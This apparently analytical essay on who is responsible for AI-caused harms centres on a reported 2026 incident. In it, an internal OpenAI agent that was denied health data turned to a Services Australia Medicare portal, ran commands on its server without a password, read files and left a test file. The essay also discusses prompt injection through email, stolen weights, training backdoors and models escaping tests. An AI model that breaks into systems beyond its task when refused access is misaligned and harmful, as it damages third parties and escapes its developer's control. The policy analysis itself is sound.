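In one Australian incident, the damage fell on a party that had no agreement with the developer about its tests. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

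On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was working on a request to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to send instructions through the portal's public reporting page, without a password, and make the server run them. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

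Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes a similar assurance from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that the breach may also have compromised three other government systems.

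The warning took a long time to arrive.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |

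News of OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. The government caused part of that delay. But a supplier's contract would normally name somebody to contact about a security problem, while OpenAI used an address the government meant for people it had no existing relationship with.

Either organisation could have prevented the breach. Services Australia ran a server with a serious flaw, which a human attacker could also have used. OWASP's web list has covered that kind of flaw for two decades, so the agency already had advice on it. OpenAI ran an agent that looked for another way in when it was denied access, and the agency had no way of knowing about that agent.

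Most of the ways someone becomes responsible for an unlisted risk did little to help the Australian agency. A table dividing responsibilities between OpenAI and its customers would have had no row for a government server that neither owned. The harm was also far below California's legal threshold for a catastrophic risk. The government eventually set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law, which is still only planned for 2027.

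A liability rule like the one in the SAFE AI Act would have given Services Australia a clearer claim, at least if the rule protected foreign victims. But the agency learned of the breach only because OpenAI told it. Suppose such an incident costs its victim $2 million and has a one in four chance of being discovered. The developer then expects to pay 0.25 × $2 million = $500,000, so it would not spend $1 million on a safeguard that prevents the incident, even though society would gain from the safeguard.

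Liability could even make companies search less thoroughly for incidents, since they would have to pay for every one they find. OpenAI found the breach by searching the records of billions of evaluation and training runs. A liability rule would therefore work better with a separate duty to monitor tests and notify victims, backed by a penalty for failing to look.

### Owners for the four hazards

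In the hospital example, the likely owners and the remaining gaps are as follows.

| Hazard | Likely owner | Why | What still lacks an owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in an email | The software firm for the assistant's limits; the developer for the model's resistance; the hospital towards its patients | Control and contract | Little, if the contracts divide the work clearly |
| An employee copies the weights | The developer | Control, and statute for the largest developers | The losses of people whom the buyer harms |
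| A backdoor added in training | The developer for prevention; the software firm for limiting the damage | Control, and in general terms the AI Act for the most powerful models | Proof for customers that somebody checks who can edit the training data |
| An unreleased model acts outside its test | The developer for containment | Control, and statute if the harm could be catastrophic | Prompt notice and compensation for owners of the affected computers |

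The developer is the obvious party to prevent a model from escaping, but it is unclear who is responsible for the loss when an escape does moderate damage. The people whose computers the model entered bear that loss unless a court or a new law decides otherwise. Responsibility is similarly unclear when someone steals a model's weights, because a fraud victim would struggle to show that the fraudster used a stolen model and that the developer had guarded it badly.

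### Whether owners matter more than lists

CoSAI regards unclear ownership as the main problem and holds that each component of an AI system should have exactly one accountable party. Otherwise, after an incident, the model's provider blames the customer's settings, the cloud company blames the customer, and the application's programmers blame the model. A good reason to prefer this to a longer list is that an owner can deal with hazards nobody has written down. Someone accountable for keeping a model's weights secret has to consider bribery and faulty backups, even if a list covers only outsiders who query the model.

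Even when every component of an AI system has an owner, nobody may be responsible for the combination. In CoSAI's example, a malicious prompt makes a chatbot disclose personal data. The model's provider is accountable for the model's weakness, the platform for isolating customers from each other, the application's developer for access to the data, and the deploying organisation for classifying it. Each could do a defensible job and the data could still leak, because each relied on protection that another party didn't provide. The cascading problem in linked military computers followed the same pattern.

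CoSAI makes the deploying organisation responsible for having incident response procedures. In the hospital example, the hospital therefore has to coordinate the response, although it knows the least about the model. It can do so only if its suppliers have to answer its questions. A powerful supplier may also use a responsibility table to pass duties to customers who can't perform them, and the table will still look complete.

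An owner also needs to know what to do. The software firm's programmers clearly own the assistant's code, but a programmer who has never heard of prompt injection may let the assistant follow instructions in every email. OWASP's ten entries would help that programmer far more than another column of names.

Specialists have already described hazards inside AI developers, such as stolen weights, poisoned training data and models that escape their test environments, and the largest developers employ many of those specialists. The main thing outsiders lack is someone who has to answer their questions, warn them and pay for the damage. Assigning those duties would probably help more than adding another entry to a list of risks.

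The Medicare breach gives a rough idea of how much a notification deadline could help. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August and wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. A duty to notify victims within three days of documenting a breach would have brought the warning forward by at least 26 days. During that time, anyone else who found the flaw in the portal could have exploited it.
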